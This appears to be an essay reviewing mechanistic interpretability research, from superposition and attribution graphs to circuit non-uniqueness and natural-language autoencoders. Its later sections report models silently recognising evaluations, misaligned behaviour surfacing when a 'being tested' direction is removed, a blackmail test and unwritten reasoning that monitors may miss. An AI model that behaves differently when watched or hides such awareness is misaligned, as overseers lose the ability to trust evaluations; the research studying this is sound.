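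Superposition may also remain in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the stream. The model has 458,752 neurons, but the stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of those vectors could all be at right angles to one another. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their outputs would have to overlap. Clear neurons would therefore remove one reason for using dictionaries, but researchers may still want dictionaries to find out what the stream contains at a given point.

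### Is there one true decomposition?

Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that a network has a single correct set of parts. Researchers often write about finding a network's "true" features, and so treat feature splitting as a sign that they have not yet found the right dictionary. Williams and colleagues compare this with biology, where mechanisms nest inside one another and no level is the only real one. They recommend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that science often needs several models that divide the same thing in different ways. On this view, we should judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and the best one may depend on our purpose.

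Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are closer to the view that there is something definite to find. They think a network that has learned a general solution contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour in the computations that lead from input to output. They call the ideal statement of this explanation the *ur-explanation* and argue that there is only one. A proposed explanation is *faithful* if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, not just if it gives the same outputs.

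This standard is useful because it explains how an account of a network can be wrong even if it predicts every output. For example, the clock method would be the wrong explanation of a network that uses the pizza method.

But matching the activations doesn't settle which units to use. If two activations are 3 and 1, we can report them as 3 and 1 or as a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. We can work out either description from the other, so if one matches the network, so does the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think good explanations compress what they explain, so they could prefer the shorter explanation. That would often favour one description, but the choice would still depend on which inputs we wanted to cover and how much error we would accept, and people with different purposes could reasonably choose differently.

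Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the relevant variables are generally not neurons but unseen entities that researchers have to posit, like subatomic particles. The results of Arora and colleagues make this less convincing, at least for the tasks they studied.

Pluralism about the level of detail seems right. A neuron for cars and a set of neurons for different kinds of car can both belong to good explanations, just as a tile can be both red and scarlet. So can an item for base64 and the three items it splits into.

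Some disagreements between decompositions do not come from differences of purpose, as when two autoencoders produce different items only because they had different random starts. Researchers can still check whether changing an item has the effect that its description predicts, and reject the item if it does not. Each neuron also applies its rule separately whatever we want to know, which is a reason to count neurons, but not arbitrary directions, as real working parts. Neurons are therefore a good place to start, but an explanation may need larger units built from them, as an explanation of Jonas and Kording's chip needs adders as well as transistors.

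Shone and Dunlap's second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), shows how purpose can matter in practice. They used selected neurons both to detect harmful text and to change how models behave. The neurons changed behaviour about as well as methods that need training. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An engineer who only wants to detect harmful text may therefore do better with a classifier, even if the neurons give a better idea of what the model is doing.

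## How much of a network's behaviour the explanations leave out

Whether researchers explain a language model by its neurons or by the items in a dictionary, their explanation won't account for everything the model does. The part it leaves out is the explanation's *residue*. The explanation of the network that adds modulo 113 left almost no residue, but nobody has come close to this with a large language model.

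### Measuring what is missing

Researchers usually measure the residue by substitution:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record its loss.
2. Replace part of the model with what the explanation predicts that part would do.
3. Run the model on the same text again and see how much the loss has risen.

A language model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the loss is 2.0, *p* is typically e⁻², or 13.5 per cent. If the substitution raises the loss by 2.9 per cent, as Goodfire's removal of weak neuron activations did, *p* falls to 12.8 per cent, a seemingly trivial drop.

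But engineers pay a great deal for improvements of this size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 language models. For a model that makes the best use of its training compute *C*, the formula implies roughly

loss = 1.69 + *kC*^−0.154,

where *k* is a constant. No amount of compute removes the 1.69, because text is never fully predictable. More compute can reduce only the other 0.31 of our model's loss. The substitution raises this part to 0.368, which is the loss of a model trained with less compute by a factor of

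(0.368/0.31)^(1/0.154) ≈ 3.

So a rise of 2.9 per cent can cost as much as two thirds of the training compute.

Some measures obscure how much an explanation leaves out. Suppose that deleting a layer's activity raises a model's loss from 2.0 to 10, while replacing it with the explanation's version raises the loss only to 2.4. The explanation has recovered 95 per cent of the difference, but by the same formula relating loss to compute, a model trained with less than a two-hundredth of the compute would also reach 2.4. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported that replacing GPT-4's activity at one layer with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million items raised its loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

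The comparison with compute is only a guide. A large model with one damaged layer may still have a lot of knowledge that a small model lacks. The average loss can also hide a rare behaviour. If an explanation leaves out something the model does once in a million tokens, and the loss on that token rises by 10, the average rises by only 0.00001.

*Causal scrubbing* is a stricter test. Any explanation implies that some changes inside the model should make no difference to the result. Researchers make those changes by swapping in activations from other inputs, then check whether the model still does as well. In *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), Gao writes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so researchers use weaker ones.

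Removing a part can also mislead, because the rest of the system may compensate for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with zebra finches. Silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. In language models, later layers partly compensate when researchers switch off some of the attention, and how much they compensate depends on the input. A small rise in loss therefore doesn't prove that the removed part did little.

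### The error terms in attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, made the residue visible in their explanations. They worked at Anthropic and wanted to show, for one prompt at a time, how a model reaches its next token:

1. Train a dictionary to imitate the model's layers of neurons. Each item reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
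2. Put the dictionary in place of the neurons. This gives a *replacement model*.
3. For the chosen prompt, add an error term at each layer, equal to the true output of the neurons minus the dictionary's output. Hold the attention fixed as it was in the original model.
4. Draw an *attribution graph*, with arrows showing how much each token, item and error term contributes to later items and to the answer.
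5. Remove the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth as many points in the graph and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour it explained.

Without the error terms, the study's best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in half the test cases. The test excluded cases in which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so the score on ordinary text would probably be higher.

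Adding the error terms makes the output match exactly with any dictionary, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. Even if the dictionary produced nothing, the error terms would supply the neurons' whole output. Ameisen and colleagues accept that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism. To test the mechanism, they changed items in the original model and checked whether later items and the answer changed as predicted from the graph. The changes mostly matched the predictions, at least roughly.

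An error term has arrows leading out of it but none leading in, so it is a primitive of the graph. It is an odd one, because researchers usually choose primitives they understand to some degree. Surface energy in Griffith's theory was a single quantity that he could measure separately, whereas an error term is whatever the dictionary missed on that prompt. It is not a brute fact, though, because the original network computes it from earlier activity by known arithmetic.

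The graphs also leave out why attention moves information from one token to another. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to items for their first letters, and from there to an item for saying "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, and their method takes attention as given.

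In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the same team reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that newer dictionaries have clearer items but have brought no progress in understanding the error term, which "might even be irreducible". The error may be irreducible for dictionaries, which can only approximate features such as the circle of weekdays, but that would not mean every kind of explanation must leave the same error.

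### Larger models need more neurons

Explanations made of neurons have no error terms of this kind, but they can be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its loss within 2.9 per cent of normal, the same rise as in Goodfire's test. It covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The post was signed only by the account inneratom-ai and was its first on the forum, so readers have no earlier work there to judge it by, but anyone can repeat the measurements on the same models.

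| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Part of the rise may come from the test, because larger models have lower losses and a 2.9 per cent margin therefore allows them a smaller absolute error.

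inneratom-ai also looked again at the model Goodfire had tested. It sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts, and one further group handles every token. Goodfire kept 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts but left the shared group alone. Counting that group too, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12 per cent, which is still more than the original figure suggests.

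At ten words per neuron, a full account of how the largest Gemma model handles one token would take nearly three million words. Narrower questions need much shorter accounts. For example, Arora and colleagues found roughly 200 neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects. So a large model may be easy to explain one question at a time but still be far too big for anyone to understand as a whole.

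### Explanations that hold only for some inputs

Every measure of what an explanation leaves out depends on the text that researchers run through the model. testingthewaters proposes using unusual text to check whether the explanation lets us predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. If it doesn't, the explanation may only be restating what the prompt is about.

A mathematician commenting on *An ambitious vision for interpretability* asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for each region of the data but none that covers them all. This happens with flat maps, which can show any small region of the earth almost exactly but always distort the whole. Mapmakers can use an atlas instead because they know how neighbouring pages fit together and which page a town is on.

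It may be hard to tell which explanation of a language model's behaviour applies to a new input, or whether any does. Galileo's rule for falling bodies is useful near the ground because we know roughly where it stops working. Researchers seldom know where their explanation of a circuit stops working. An explanation that works on ordinary text does explain the model's behaviour on that text, but it's weak evidence about what the model would do with a very unusual prompt.

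### When several circuits fit

Researchers often accept a circuit as an explanation if it reproduces the behaviour by itself. A very small network shows why this may not pick out a single circuit. Suppose the network has to say whether two inputs, *a* and *b*, are different, where each is 0 or 1. It calculates

½[ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)] + ½[ReLU(*a* + *b*) − 2ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)]

and answers "different" if the result is above ¼. Each bracket equals 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. If we delete the first pair of neurons, the result is ½ or 0, so every answer is still right. The same is true if we delete the second pair. One researcher could therefore explain the network by subtraction and another by addition, and both circuits would pass the test.

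Even one neuron can be interpreted in two ways. If a neuron is active only when both its inputs are active, it seems to compute "and". But if we let *inactive* stand for "true", its output is true whenever at least one input is true, so it computes "or".

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical tasks and kept them small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have many logical readings. They also started from an algorithm and looked for it by intervening on the network, and found that several algorithms fitted the same network and that one algorithm could fit different parts of it.

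These results come from applying the usual tests to very small networks. A stricter test can rule out some of the candidate explanations. In the example, neither pair alone gives the network's exact result of 1, so only an explanation with both pairs matches all the numbers. Zhong and colleagues similarly used scores, not just answers, to compare the clock and pizza formulas. Explanations that differ in their parts may also agree at a higher level. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed.

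Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. That seems right for many purposes. But two circuits that give the same output on every tested input could give different outputs on a new one, and then it matters which one the network uses.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham examine how much computation it takes to find circuits. One problem they study is finding the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. Trying every set is infeasible, since even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets.

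They proved that this problem and many like it are *NP-hard*. A method that always solved an NP-hard problem in a time that grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size would let us solve thousands of other well-known problems efficiently too. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. Many of the circuit problems stay hard even if we accept an approximate answer.

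The proofs concern the worst case among all networks of a simple layered type. Training might produce networks whose circuits are easier to find. With enough time, a computer could always answer these questions, unlike the undecidable questions about infinite lattices.

Adolfi and colleagues also show that some less demanding searches are easy. Suppose we switch off a network's neurons one after another in a fixed order. The output is right at the start and wrong once they are all off, so at some point switching off one more neuron makes it wrong. We can find such a point by testing halfway through the order, then halfway through the part where the change must lie, and so on. For Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons, this takes 19 tests. The neurons still on just before that point form a working circuit with at least one neuron it needs. It may not need the others, so the result is modest, but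 researchers can use the circuit as a starting point.

### Translating activity into words

Another approach makes no attempt to list parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method Anthropic uses to translate a model's activity into English. It needs two further networks, both made from copies of the model under study:

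1. Record the model's activity at one layer, on one token, as a list of numbers.
2. Give this list to the first copy, the *verbalizer*, in place of a word in its prompt. It writes a description.
3. Give only the description to the second copy, the *reconstructor*, which tries to recover the numbers.
4. Measure the squared distance between its numbers and the true ones.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to make the distance smaller. Adjust the verbalizer to make it more likely to write descriptions that led to small distances.

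Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first taught the verbalizer to summarise the preceding text, using examples from another Claude model. Its descriptions then accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activity, and for 60 to 80 per cent after full training. The remaining 20 to 40 per cent is also unexplained, though we can't compare it directly with a rise in loss.

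The descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could check in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

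In another test, Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit before Claude began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, with matching changes elsewhere, then converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. This tended to make the second line end in "mouse" or "house", but it worked only about half the time.

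Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude knew it was being tested and didn't say so. They read descriptions for 50 random tokens of each response. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of the responses showed such signs, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 responses showed signs, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But in a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than Claude had openly expressed. So the rates are much more useful for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often Claude suspects a test.

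The descriptions often contain false claims. For example, the verbalizer's description of a text about Korean historical records included a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred on several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

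### An explainer that nobody has explained

The verbalizer is itself a large network, and nobody has fully explained how it works. Someone could train a second verbalizer to describe it, but would then need a third to describe the second, which seems to be the same regress as in Philo's story of the elephant.

But we can have good reason to trust a description without being able to explain the verbalizer. People relied on thermometers long before anyone could explain heat, because different thermometers agreed with one another and with obvious facts such as the freezing of water. The Russian answers provide a similar check. The researchers found the faulty data, and they could have done so without knowing anything about how the verbalizer works.

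However, the checks are weakest for claims about a model's thinking, which are the ones we most want to check. Researchers can compare a claim about the text with the text, but they have no independent record of what a model "suspects". *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a verbalizer can hallucinate the thinking it is supposed to monitor. This is more worrying because the verbalizer has learned to write plausible summaries, so it will sound plausible even when it is wrong. It also began as a copy of the model under study, so the two may share blind spots.

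Alternatively, the words may carry a code that the reconstructor can read but we cannot. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

Even a perfect description would leave much unexplained. We would learn from it that Claude was representing a rabbit at the end of the first line, but not how its weights produced that representation or how the representation led to the rhyme. The method is therefore more like a good instrument than an account of the mechanism, and researchers can use it to find new and precise things to explain.

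### Impossible, or not worth finishing now?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject attempts to explain networks from their parts. They point to years of work with few practical results, and doubt that anyone could compress a terabyte of weights into an explanation a person could grasp. They recommend starting from large-scale patterns of activity instead.

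A terabyte would fill about a million books, so nobody will hold an account of every weight in mind. But an explanation can be complete without fitting in one person's mind, and much of a model's detail consists of separate facts about the world. We can understand how a library works without reading its books. The argument from size is more convincing against the hope of *predicting* everything a model will do, since its behaviour depends on those facts.

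A reader's comment on Gao's essay strengthens the argument by extending it to a weaker requirement, that a person could answer any particular question about the model given enough time. To be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which means accounting for the rest of the model. This is a serious objection to certainty, but it still allows answers that are well supported and sometimes wrong, as most answers in biology are.

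Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up the aim of complete reverse-engineering without calling it impossible. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), they say that its progress disappointed them and that the errors of dictionaries show no sign of going away. They now choose a practical task related to safety and start with the simplest method that might work.

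Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at recognising tests and at first showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing ones. When Anthropic researchers subtracted from its internal activity a direction associated with being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. They had found this direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but we can't tell from it whether a fuller understanding would have revealed something else that the tests missed.

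Gao compares current methods to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can show a programmer several false assumptions at once. He also expects methods we understand to be more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to show warning signs before they fail.

Gao's evidence of progress comes from networks trained to have few connections. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, to explain how a model picks out the right name in a sentence. In Gao's networks, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviour of similar complexity. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gao's team built these networks to be simple. Nobody has shown that the method is affordable for the largest models either. Gao proposes the goal of a fully interpretable GPT-1,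 a small model from 2018, and admits that complete understanding "might not even be possible".

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved closer to Nanda's position. In *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey writes that the team's main aim was once to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, and that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more.

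Lindsey and Nanda are judging how to spend the next year or two, and the practical results reasonably support their judgement. Neither that judgement nor the results on circuits shows that the unexplained part of a network's behaviour can't keep shrinking. Méloux and colleagues found too many explanations rather than too few, and Adolfi and colleagues showed that one kind of search is hard in the worst case. If most researchers now turn to other work, though, we will take longer to learn whether a complete explanation of even a small language model is possible.
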